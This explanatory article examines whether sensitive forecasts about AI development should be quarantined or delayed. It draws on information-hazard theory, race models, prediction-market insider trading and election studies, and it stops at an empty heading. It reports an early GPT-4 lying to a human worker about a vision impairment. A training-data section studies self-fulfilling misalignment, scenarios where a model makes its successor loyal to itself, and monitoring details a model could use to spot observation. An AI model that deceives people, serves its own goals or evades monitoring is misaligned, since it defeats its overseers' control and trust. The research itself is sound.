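# Withholding and Delaying Sensitive Forecasts about AI Development

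## What counts as a sensitive AI forecast, and what do quarantine and delay mean?

A sensitive AI forecast is a prediction about AI development whose publication might plausibly cause serious harm, whether or not the prediction proves accurate. The usual worry is racing. A credible claim that some very capable system is two years away might lead rival developers to hurry and spend less time on safety. The forecasters work in universities, nonprofit institutes, online forecasting platforms and AI companies, and have no common rule about what to publish and when. The debate is over whether they should hold some forecasts back, for how long, and who gets to decide.

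### The main kinds of forecast

A forecast is a claim about a future state of AI, made before anyone can know the outcome. The most familiar kind gives an arrival date, usually for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such forecasts for the research organisation RAND. (The researchers say that language models drafted most of the text, which they then checked.) AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for a 50 percent chance of machines that outperform humans at every task. A survey one year earlier gave 2060. In early 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters, was about 2033, though its criteria for AGI were easier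 to meet. The 2023 survey also gave a date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, so a forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which milestone it refers to.

A trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recall a well-known success from the 1995 first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Much current work extrapolates time horizons instead. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person takes rather than how long the system runs. Sarma and colleagues cite a December 2025 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which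 put the 50 percent time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Later models have gone well past that mark. Extending the trend from that test result to 2028 would be a forecast.

Scenarios describe a possible course of events, often without a probability. RAND built a series of exercises around a scenario called Two Moonshots, and participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. So a scenario can move people to act even when nobody claims it is likely.

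Other forecasts concern the inputs to AI, such as chips, computing power, money and data. Moore's Law is the classic example. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors per chip followed a regular curve. The Semiconductor Industry Association eventually adopted the curve in its technology roadmap, by which time it was hard to separate the prediction from the industry's plan.

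The last category is a developer's internal predictions for its next model. Before spending heavily on a large training run, a company can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their error rates and use it to estimate the large model's error. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that this error may fall smoothly as computing power grows while scores on particular tasks often change erratically. A company may therefore predict the error well and still be unsure what the model will be able to do. Even so, it knows its own training plans and results, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

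Most forecasts of all these kinds are harmless. The survey median of 2047 has been public for years, and one more article that repeats it will hardly change any developer's plans. A leading company's internal prediction that its next model will take over most of its research could change those plans if other developers learned of it. A forecast's sensitivity depends on how people who read and believe it are likely to react, so the author's standing can matter as much as the content.

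### Withholding a forecast, a model, a method or a test result

Most discussion of what AI researchers should withhold concerns models and research findings. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but declined to release in full at once, citing "concerns about malicious applications". *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes how some researchers supported the decision, while others thought it futile or a bid for publicity.

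Misusing a model requires access to it, so a developer can keep the model's files to itself and still let outsiders use the system under supervision, which specialists call structured access. Exploiting a method requires the skill and hardware to carry it out. A test result describes what a system can already do, and another evaluator with access to the system can check it.

None of this applies neatly to forecasts. "AGI by 2029" fits in a text message, and nobody can be given supervised access to a date. Nobody needs hardware to act on it either. An outsider with the same public data may reach the same conclusion a month later, in which case withholding the forecast keeps it secret for only a month. Forecasts also go stale in a way that recipes do not, since a warning about 2029 is of very little use in 2030. The closest parallel in the older literature is a remark in *How to design an AI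 ethics board* (2023), which treats publishing research as a separate risk from releasing models and adds that publications can fuel harmful narratives, such as "arms race" rhetoric. As with a forecast, the danger there lies in what readers come to believe.

A forecast is harder to separate from a method once the forecaster gives reasons. An engineer can't build anything from a researcher's bare statement that AGI is five years away. But suppose she explains that a technique few laboratories have tried keeps improving as she scales it up, and includes her curves. She has then also published a research lead, which may be more dangerous than the forecast. Similarly, a forecast that rests on an unpublished evaluation can reveal the evaluation, and a company that publishes its internal scaling curve reveals some of its training results. An author can publish the date and withhold the argument,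 but then readers can't judge whether the date is well supported.

### Information hazards

The vocabulary for this kind of worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk created when people spread, or might spread, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The paper sorts these hazards into many types. Because it covers information in general, many of the types (spoilers, embarrassing facts, addictive entertainment) have nothing to do with AI forecasts, but several apply with some stretching.

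Three of them concern how information spreads. An idea hazard arises when a general idea creates risk even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb, since just showing that a bomb is possible can help others build one. A forecast that some approach will work within three years is a weaker version of that demonstration. An attention hazard arises when someone increases risk by pointing to facts that are already public. Using only public data is therefore a poor defence for a forecaster, who may be showing readers which of many public trends matters. A signaling hazard arises when a statement reveals something about whoever makes it. When the head of an AI company gives a short timeline, rivals learn something about how the company's research is going, or how it wants them to think it is going.

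Other types concern the information's effect. In what he calls enemy and competitiveness hazards, information strengthens an adversary or a rival. Formal race models examine when knowing a rival's position makes developers take more risk. A norm hazard threatens conduct that depends on shared expectations. If each developer tests carefully because it expects the others to, a forecast that persuades them all that the final stage of the race has begun may end the careful testing.

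The unveiling hazard is perhaps the most interesting for forecasts. Some cooperation survives only because nobody knows certain facts. Bostrom illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. While the players don't know which round is the last, each has a reason to cooperate now so that the other will cooperate next time. If they learn the number of rounds, that reason disappears in the final round. Both can foresee this, so it also disappears in the round before, and so on back to the first. A confident forecast of when one developer will pull decisively ahead is much like telling the players which round is last, though how far real companies resemble these players is an open question.

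Withholding a forecast can itself create what Bostrom calls an information asymmetry hazard, which arises when one party to a transaction knows something the other does not. The few people who hold an unpublished AI forecast are in that position with everyone they trade or negotiate with.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, which is awkward for forecasts. Nobody knows whether a forecast is true when it is published, and a mistaken forecast of imminent AGI could set off a race as easily as a correct one. The definition of a sensitive forecast therefore includes the words "whether or not the prediction proves accurate". Bostrom's definition could also be kept by saying that a false forecast still conveys a true fact, namely that a respected forecaster believes it. Bostrom reasons similarly about an imagined man who drinks sea water because a scripture tells him to. The command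 is bad advice, but it is true that the scripture contains it. Dropping the requirement of truth is simpler than applying this reasoning to every false forecast.

### Quarantine, delay, default release and tiered access

In his closing discussion, Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. When a response is necessary, his options include bans, secrecy, investing less in finding things out, changing the format, and sometimes providing more information. He does not list a hold with a time limit. Whittlestone and Ovadya offer a more useful starting point for that, because they divide the release of research into content (what the author releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom).

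*Quarantine* restricts a forecast to named people while somebody decides about its release. By itself, it has no time limit.

A *mandatory delay* is a waiting period before publication that the author is not free to waive. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was voluntary, however long it lasted, because the company could have ended it at any time.

*Default release* means that the forecast is published when the delay period ends unless someone justifies an extension. Without this rule, inattention alone can turn a delay into permanent suppression.

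*Tiered access* gives different audiences different amounts of detail, so it changes both content and distribution. An author can use it alone or combine it with a delay.

Suppose an institute finishes a sensitive forecast on 1 March. At first, only five named reviewers see it (quarantine). The rules the institute works under forbid publication for 90 days (mandatory delay). A government office receives the full argument in the first week, while the public will get only the range of dates and a summary (tiered access). The public version appears on 30 May because nobody has made a case for a longer hold (default release). Each element can exist without the others, so a critic might accept the 90-day delay but reject the government's privileged access.

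### The 2020 Delphi study

Specialists had raised the question of guarding forecasts by 2020. That year, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts first answer separately and then respond to a summary of everyone's answers, to draw up a research agenda for AI forecasting. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part, and asked them open questions about what researchers in the field should work on. They then merged the answers into a list. Twelve of the 15 rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility, and could skip any item.

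One question was what information hazards AI forecasts carry and how best to decide about guarding and disseminating forecasting data. It scored 4.17 for importance and 3.99 for feasibility, against averages of 3.83 and 3.35 across all the questions, and it ranked among the ten most important. Only ten experts rated its importance and eight its feasibility. The ten importance ratings had a standard deviation of 0.65, which gives a standard error of about 0.2, so the lead of 0.34 over the average is suggestive at best. The question also covered both guarding and disseminating data, so a high score could have come from someone who mainly wanted forecasts to reach more policymakers or from someone who wanted them withheld.

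The agenda does not discuss the item further. Its discussion of dissemination proposes studying how different scenario techniques affect an audience, reviewing known failures in communicating probabilities, and drawing lessons from climate and natural-disaster forecasting, all of which concern how to communicate a forecast. Elsewhere the agenda includes the question of how to formulate AI timelines so that they "maximize benefits and minimize harms", but the paragraph under that question does not discuss the harms. A footnote mentions that significant work on scenarios circulates only through collaboration platforms such as Google Docs. The footnote gives no reason, so this might be an informal quarantine or just a convenient way to share drafts.

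The question has not obviously become a higher priority for the field since the study. The 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues has a section on how forecasts shape what they predict, but none of its eight main recommendations concerns when to withhold a forecast. It recommends more methods, more independent checking and faster monitoring. The closest recommendation is that AI companies track how far AI is automating their own research, in formats that would let them share the figures if coordination became necessary.

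### Whether any compulsory rule exists

As of October 2026, there appears to be no statute, regulation or binding industry code that specifically requires anyone to wait before publishing an AI forecast.

Existing policies are voluntary. Conjecture, an AI research organisation, has published a policy on hazardous information, and *How to design an AI ethics board* says that most AI companies probably have similar policies that they keep private. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, also has a publication policy. Other fields have established procedures, such as classifying microorganisms by risk and coordinating the disclosure of software flaws, but nobody has extended them to predictions about AI. Ordinary confidentiality agreements may stop a company's employees from revealing its internal predictions, but they typically have no release date, which makes them a poor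 model for a delay. Governments can also classify forecasts by their own staff, and a rule requiring this might never become public.

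## How could a published AI forecast cause harm?

A forecast has no effect until people read it, believe it at least partly and act differently. Anyone who claims that a forecast is dangerous therefore has to identify the readers and explain what they would do differently because of it. Investors might move money into a line of research. Rivals or attackers might take up a project they had thought hopeless, or copy a method from the forecaster's explanation. People who see the forecast early might trade on it. The forecast might also help bring about the outcome it describes, and some researchers now extend this worry to AI systems that learn from the text of old predictions.

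### Drawing money and attention to a line of work

Suppose a respected institute predicts that a particular way of training AI agents will let the agents run their own research by 2029. Investors who believe this expect an earlier return and put more money into the approach. Managers move researchers to it, partly because they expect their competitors to do the same. The work then goes faster than it would have without the forecast, and companies in a hurry may cut the time they spend on safety testing.

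The first step in this chain is that investors react to forecasts, and some evidence for this comes from outside AI. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, a live forecast from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight drew biased conclusions from partial vote counts. At about 8:15 p.m. it gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the House of Representatives. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that the odds of a Republican win on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50 percent, and US government bond yields briefly jumped by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Financial experts doubted that this was noise, because little else was happening in the United States and the only open market was in Britain, where it was one in the morning. So a mistaken forecast seems to have influenced trading. Still, some traders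 may have been misreading the same partial counts on their own, and a bond trade is much easier to reverse than a decision to build a data centre.

OpenAI tried to study acceleration in AI more directly before it released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety document, uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and faster AI timelines. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters based on their results in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect concrete indicators of this risk. They predicted that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity than the model's predecessor, GPT-3, had received would each reduce acceleration.

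OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch, partly, it said, because of acceleration risk. It did not wait the further six months and gave no reason in the card. OpenAI also wrote that it had learned from recent deployments that a quiet publicity strategy can have limited effect, particularly when a release gives people access to new capabilities. It did not name those deployments, but ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, was probably one of them.

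Nobody can check the forecasters' predictions, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and there is no delayed September launch to compare it with. The forecasters earned their track records on questions whose answers eventually became known, unlike questions about an option the company rejected. OpenAI also published no effect sizes, and it called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental". The exercise is useful evidence that skilled forecasters found the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't measure how much a delay slows anyone down.

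The exercise was also about a model that people could use. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products. A forecast would have to create that demand by persuasion alone, because readers can't try it out and show the results to their friends. Quiet publication may therefore work better for forecasts than for chatbots.

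The worry about investment looks weaker given how many forecasts investors can already read. One more will usually change their minds very little, unless its author has private information or unusual authority. A forecast can also slow a race. OpenAI's Charter, which the company quotes in the card, commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter's example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", is a forecast, and other developers can hardly act on it if its authors keep it secret.

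### Showing rivals or attackers that something is feasible

Many projects never start because nobody knows whether they would work. A company may see three possible routes to some capability and have the money for only one. If forecasters at a leading laboratory predict that one of the routes will succeed within three years, the company learns that people with better information think the goal is within reach, and it can drop the other two routes. The forecast contains no technical details, as in Bostrom's example of the atomic bomb, but it saves the company a lot of searching.

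Evaluators face a similar problem when they report what a system can already do. A published result that a model is good at cyberattacks might lead a government to invest in offensive programmes or in digital repression. The supporting material can be more harmful than the result, because someone could train another model on the test questions or reuse the prompts and training techniques that brought out the dangerous skill. If the evaluators deliberately trained a dangerous model for their research, someone could steal it.

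Results shared before a launch can also alert competitors to a coming product, and they may rush their own release. Competitors may also learn from results on dangerous skills that they are falling behind, because those skills tend to rise with general ability. Formal race models examine this situation. Two other hazards relate more to the tests than to the reports. Developers may train their models to pass a well-known safety test, which improves the models only superficially. A test can also do harm while it runs. OpenAI reported that when outside evaluators tested an early GPT-4, the model messaged a human worker and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

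Publishing a forecast carries most of the same risks as reporting evaluation results, and one possible compromise for evaluators would also suit forecasters. Developers could tell each other only that a model has passed some high threshold and withhold the detailed scores until release. A forecaster could similarly publish "probably before 2030" instead of a specific month and a probability curve.

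The usual reply is that capable rivals and attackers will find out anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines this reply in a framework for deciding whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The framework covers AI research that people might misuse, but most of it also applies to forecasts. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would get the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could absorb and apply it. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it independently. For a forecast about what is feasible, that might be a well-funded developer with good engineers and few original ideas.

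Shevlane and Dafoe take into account whether others could make the same discovery independently. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to try to show that OpenAI's partial release was futile. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the similar-sounding argument that researchers may as well publish because some other group soon will. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field".

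Voluntary restraint by one forecaster achieves almost nothing if five other institutes are preparing the same forecast. A mandatory delay that binds all six does achieve something, so "others would publish anyway" is a poor argument against it. That objection holds only for forecasters the rule doesn't reach, such as those in other countries or those who publish anonymously.

The framework also counts the benefits to defenders, which depend on whether a good defence exists and how fast it can spread. A company can often patch a software flaw in weeks and send the patch to every user automatically, so disclosing the flaw is reasonable once the company has had time to prepare. Disclosure helps defenders less with new pathogens, since some viruses have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security.

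Publishing a forecast of misuse without technical details seems more likely to favour defenders than publishing most AI papers. Suppose a forecaster predicts that within 18 months AI systems will find flaws in old banking software faster than banks can repair them. Attackers can do little with this forecast except wait or start preparing, and many will already have expected it, while banks can begin replacing the software. The forecast may help attackers more if replacing the software takes ten years, or if they had not foreseen this kind of attack.

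Shevlane and Dafoe do not settle whether a published forecast could encourage racing, because they consider only deliberate misuse. They set aside structural risks such as military instability, and they do not weigh the broader benefits of open science against the dangers. The evidence so far on how a feasibility forecast affects other developers is mostly analogy and plausible reasoning.

### Revealing a method through the forecast's reasoning

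A forecaster who explains a surprising forecast may reveal a promising research direction as well as a predicted date, and the better the explanation, the more a rival can learn from it.

A published explanation can do damage even when no tool is released with it. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The description gave readers most of what they needed to carry out the attack. The researcher knew of no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this remedy is expensive for the apartment blocks, offices and hotels that rely on such systems.

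An AI forecaster who predicts that a particular safeguard will stop working by 2028 has to say how it will fail, and both attackers and defenders can use that explanation. Shevlane and Dafoe call this property transferability. In their example, publishing the design of a detection system helps some people build detectors and helps others evade them.

Most arguments for forecasts reveal far less. Research publications range from basic results, through detailed results, code and data, to trained models and finished tools, and a forecaster's reasoning is usually near the basic end. Only highly capable readers can turn a basic insight into a working system, and they are also the most likely to have the insight already. But publishing without code often prompts others to write the code, so this barrier may not last.

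If the danger is in two paragraphs about a training technique, an editor can cut them and publish the rest without delay. Readers then have less reason to trust the forecast, but a few outside reviewers could read the full argument and report whether it supports the conclusion. Delaying publication is better only when the argument will become harmless later, for instance because developers need three months to repair a safeguard.

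### Trading before publication

The risk of insider trading arises before publication, when anyone who knows the forecast can trade on it before the rest of the market learns of it. Suppose an institute holds a forecast for 90 days while reviewers consider it, and one reviewer expects its publication to raise a chip maker's share price. She can buy shares during the review and sell them after publication, and the people who sold to her miss out on the gain. She also has a motive to recommend a longer delay, so that she can buy more shares, and to favour a more dramatic summary.

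Prediction markets like Polymarket and Kalshi make such trading easier because people can bet on narrow questions about future events, and an AI company's employees may know some of the answers. OpenAI has fired an employee for this kind of trading. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information on external prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's policies forbid employees to use such information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. OpenAI has not revealed the employee's name or the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets concerned a forecast, a release date or something else.

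The larger known sums come from cases less closely related to AI forecasting. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, alleging that he used confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on search trends (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). Kalshi caught one of the YouTube entertainer MrBeast's video editors, who had traded about $4,000 on markets about the videos with "near-perfect" success. According to Fortune (2026), Kalshi suspended him for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal regulators, and his employer fired him.

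Nobody has shown that any of these people traded on an AI forecast. But the cases make it likely that some people with a valuable unpublished forecast would try to trade on it, particularly if it came from a leading developer and many employees had seen it.

An insider who bets on a quarantined forecast leaks information about it through the market price. If the insider bets on an early date, traders elsewhere may see an unexplained jump in the odds and infer that somebody knows something, without seeing the forecast's reasoning or caveats. Some people regard informed bets as a benefit because they give the public a better estimate sooner. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes how prediction markets have courted people with inside information on the ground that their bets provide a "signal".

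This harm is a reason to keep quarantines short and groups of reviewers small. It gives very little reason to withhold forecasts, since an institute can forbid everyone who sees an unpublished forecast from trading on it. A rule like OpenAI's covers employees, but outside reviewers and independent forecasters would need to sign a similar agreement.

### Changing the outcome that was predicted

Some forecasts alter the events they describe. If developers believe a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 and invest accordingly, AGI may arrive earlier than it otherwise would have, much as the chip industry came to plan around Moore's Law. A forecast of a disaster may also prompt precautions that prevent it, and the forecaster will then look wrong despite having done a great deal of good.

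The best measurements of such effects come from elections. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) used the time difference between mainland France and its territories to the west. French television announces a very accurate estimate of the presidential result at 8 p.m. mainland time. Until 2005, people in these territories could learn the estimate while voting was still under way there. In French Polynesia, it arrived at 9 a.m. A reform then moved the territories' vote to Saturday, a day before the mainland's, so people there no longer knew the result when they voted.

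Morton and colleagues compared the change in turnout in the western territories with the change in overseas territories to the east, which had always voted before the announcement. Average turnout rose from 46 percent in 2002 to 65 percent in 2007 in the west, and from 55 to 64 percent in the east. The difference between the two rises, about 11 percentage points before rounding, is the estimated effect of not knowing the result. Other versions of the analysis, with more elections and different adjustments, gave estimates between 6 and 18 points. The researchers found no significant effect in parliamentary elections, where each territory chooses its own representative and the mainland result matters much less. This makes an unrelated change in the western territories a less likely explanation for the rise.

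They also looked for bandwagon voting, in which people favour the expected winner. Before the reform, a candidate's lead on the mainland was associated with a lead in the western territories, and afterwards this relationship reversed. This result is much weaker than the one for turnout because it relies on only two presidential elections after the reform, each with two rounds, so there were only four mainland leads to compare. It is also unclear from the data whether voters switched candidates or more of the winner's supporters turned out.

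A smaller effect appeared in the 2017 French presidential election, when Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls before polling stations closed. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different times of day, between the two rounds, and with earlier elections. It estimates that turnout fell by around 3 to 4 percentage points after the exit polls were released.

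Pre-election forecasts are a better model for an AI forecast than exit polls, because they leave real uncertainty about the result, while exit polls come close to giving it. Westwood and colleagues studied pre-election forecasts in two experiments. In the first, 4,151 members of a US survey panel read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the expected vote share for a candidate who shared their views, some saw the candidate's probability of winning, and some saw both. The two numbers came from the same hypothetical polls, so a 55 percent vote share corresponded to an 87 percent chance of winning.

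People who saw the 55 percent vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote on average, while people who saw the 87 percent chance of winning expected 64.6 percent. Those who saw probabilities were also more certain who would win, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Part of the effect came from people mistaking the probability for a vote share. Among those shown only the probability, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within one point of it.

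The second experiment measured behaviour by having 1,171 participants play five rounds of a game between two teams. Voting for their team cost $1. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, so a vote was worth its price only if it had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the result. Before choosing whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of victory, both of which the researchers had set at random. A probability 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the projected vote share.

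The stakes in the online game were small, and the participants were not a random sample of the public. In the first experiment, around 93 percent of people said they would vote whichever number they saw. Even so, the two experiments and the French studies all support the claim that forecasts can change what people do. The experiments also indicate that a forecast's format matters as well as its content. Rewriting a sensitive forecast might therefore sometimes remove more of the harm than delaying it. A reader who sees "50 percent by 2033" may remember only "2033", and might react less if the same forecast gave a range of dates.

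It is unclear from the evidence on elections how AI developers would react. Voters stay home when they think the race is over, because one vote no longer matters. A company that reads that AGI is near might give up, but it might just as well speed up, since its own effort could decide who gets there first. Even voters sometimes respond with more effort. After a referendum in Denmark, some observers argued that an exit poll had saved the proposal by alarming its supporters, who then voted in the final hours.

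A useful experiment would randomly assign developers, investors or officials to see different AI timelines, then record their decisions. If anyone has run one, it is not well known. RAND's Two Moonshots exercises come fairly close, because participants' recommendations depended partly on how much lead time they thought they had. But participants in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their recommendations, so those recommendations may not predict what a company would do with its own money.

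### Forecasts that enter training data

Published AI forecasts can become training data for later AI systems. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which is called pretraining. They then train it further to be a helpful and safe assistant, which is called post-training. The web contains many predictions that future AI systems will deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off. When a user later addresses the model as an AI assistant, it may draw on these predictions and behave as they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI is one that acts against the goals its developers intended.

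Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they describe as the first controlled study of it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in the material about AI in their training text. One received ordinary web text, and another received web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

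The researchers then put the models through 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Some scenarios came from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario forecast. In one of these, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. For the remaining 1,503, the researchers wrote no matching documents, so that they could see whether any effect spread to new situations. These were the results before post-training:

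| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best support for the worry, since removing discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points. But the filter removed far more than forecasts. It flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, so this comparison doesn't show how much the forecasts contributed.

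Adding more stories of misbehaviour had a much smaller effect. It raised misaligned choices by 6 points, to 51 percent, on the questions those stories resembled and had no effect on the others. Each question had two options, so 51 percent is roughly what random guessing would produce. The researchers added about 5 billion tokens during pretraining alone, equivalent to 50,000 reports of 100,000 tokens each. A single forecast would add only a tiny fraction of that, even if thousands of people discussed it online.

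After post-training, when the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. This suggests that early training data can have lasting effects. But the model pretrained on additional stories of AI misbehaviour was less misaligned after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later. In other versions of the experiment, which added the stories only near the end of training, the harmful effect persisted.

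Tice and colleagues also lacked the resources to repeat each training run with a different random starting point, so they don't know how much the scores would vary by chance. They tested the models by having them pick answers to short questions, which is very different from carrying out a deception over several days. They warn that the results may not carry over to leading developers' models, which are much larger and go through more extensive post-training.

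The last row of the table has the most useful result for anyone deciding whether to publish a forecast. Adding examples of good behaviour worked far better than removing discussion of AI, though it lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. A developer can add these examples without asking forecasters to withhold their work, and can also exclude a particular document from its training data while the document remains public. Delaying publication would accomplish much less, because a forecast released too late for one model's training data will be available for the next.

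Forecasts about monitoring may deserve more care. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter out detailed discussions of how they monitor a model's written reasoning, since a model could use these to infer when somebody is watching. A forecast that explained which monitoring methods would stop working, and why, could contain that kind of detail.

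## Does knowing who is ahead make an AI race more dangerous?

Anyone who reads a credible forecast that one company will build AGI two years before its rivals learns something about who is ahead. Whether that knowledge makes the race more dangerous depends on the size of the lead, how much the rivals mind losing to each other, and how reliably the leader wins. Game theorists have built several models of this situation, and the best-known result is that more knowledge increases the danger. That result holds under narrower conditions than the paper's summary suggests.

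### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, because no other team switches on an AI.

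A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a number from 0 to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the team regards the two as equally bad. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, so it has no reason to cut corners.

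In the model, each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and some maximum, µ, equally likely. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions gains them little. When µ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins, and all the teams end up taking no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then compare three information conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows everyone's. For each condition, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

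### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

The case with full information is simple enough to work through by hand. Call the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard D. The laggard can still win by being more reckless. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard has to go just below s − D to overtake it, and its AI will then succeed with a probability of about s − D. If the laggard accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

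s − D > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. To draw level, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.1. That would be worth 0.1 to it, the same as losing to a leader with a safety level of 0.2. If the gap is 0.6, the gap divided by the enmity is 1.2, so the leader chooses full safety and there is no disaster. The same is true of any gap of 0.5 or more.

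The laggard never wins in this example, so the danger comes from the leader, which cuts its precautions because it knows a rival is close behind. A forecast of a close race could therefore make both the leader and its pursuers less careful.

### How the information conditions compare

A forecaster deciding on a general policy doesn't know in advance whether the gap will turn out to be large or small, so the average over all possible capabilities matters too. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

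| Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing assumes it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly makes it slightly more likely to win, but also raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The added risk usually outweighs the better odds. No forecaster can return today's AI companies to that condition, because each knows a great deal about its own systems, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns.

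The ranking in the table changes from row to row. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more the teams know about each other. In the first row, danger decreases as the teams know more, and they acknowledge later in the paper that public information can be safer when µ and enmity are both low.

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². When teams also know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races, whose probability falls only as 1/µ. Both conditions therefore become safer as µ grows, but risk falls faster with private information, which eventually becomes the safer condition.

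### Races in which the leader can lose

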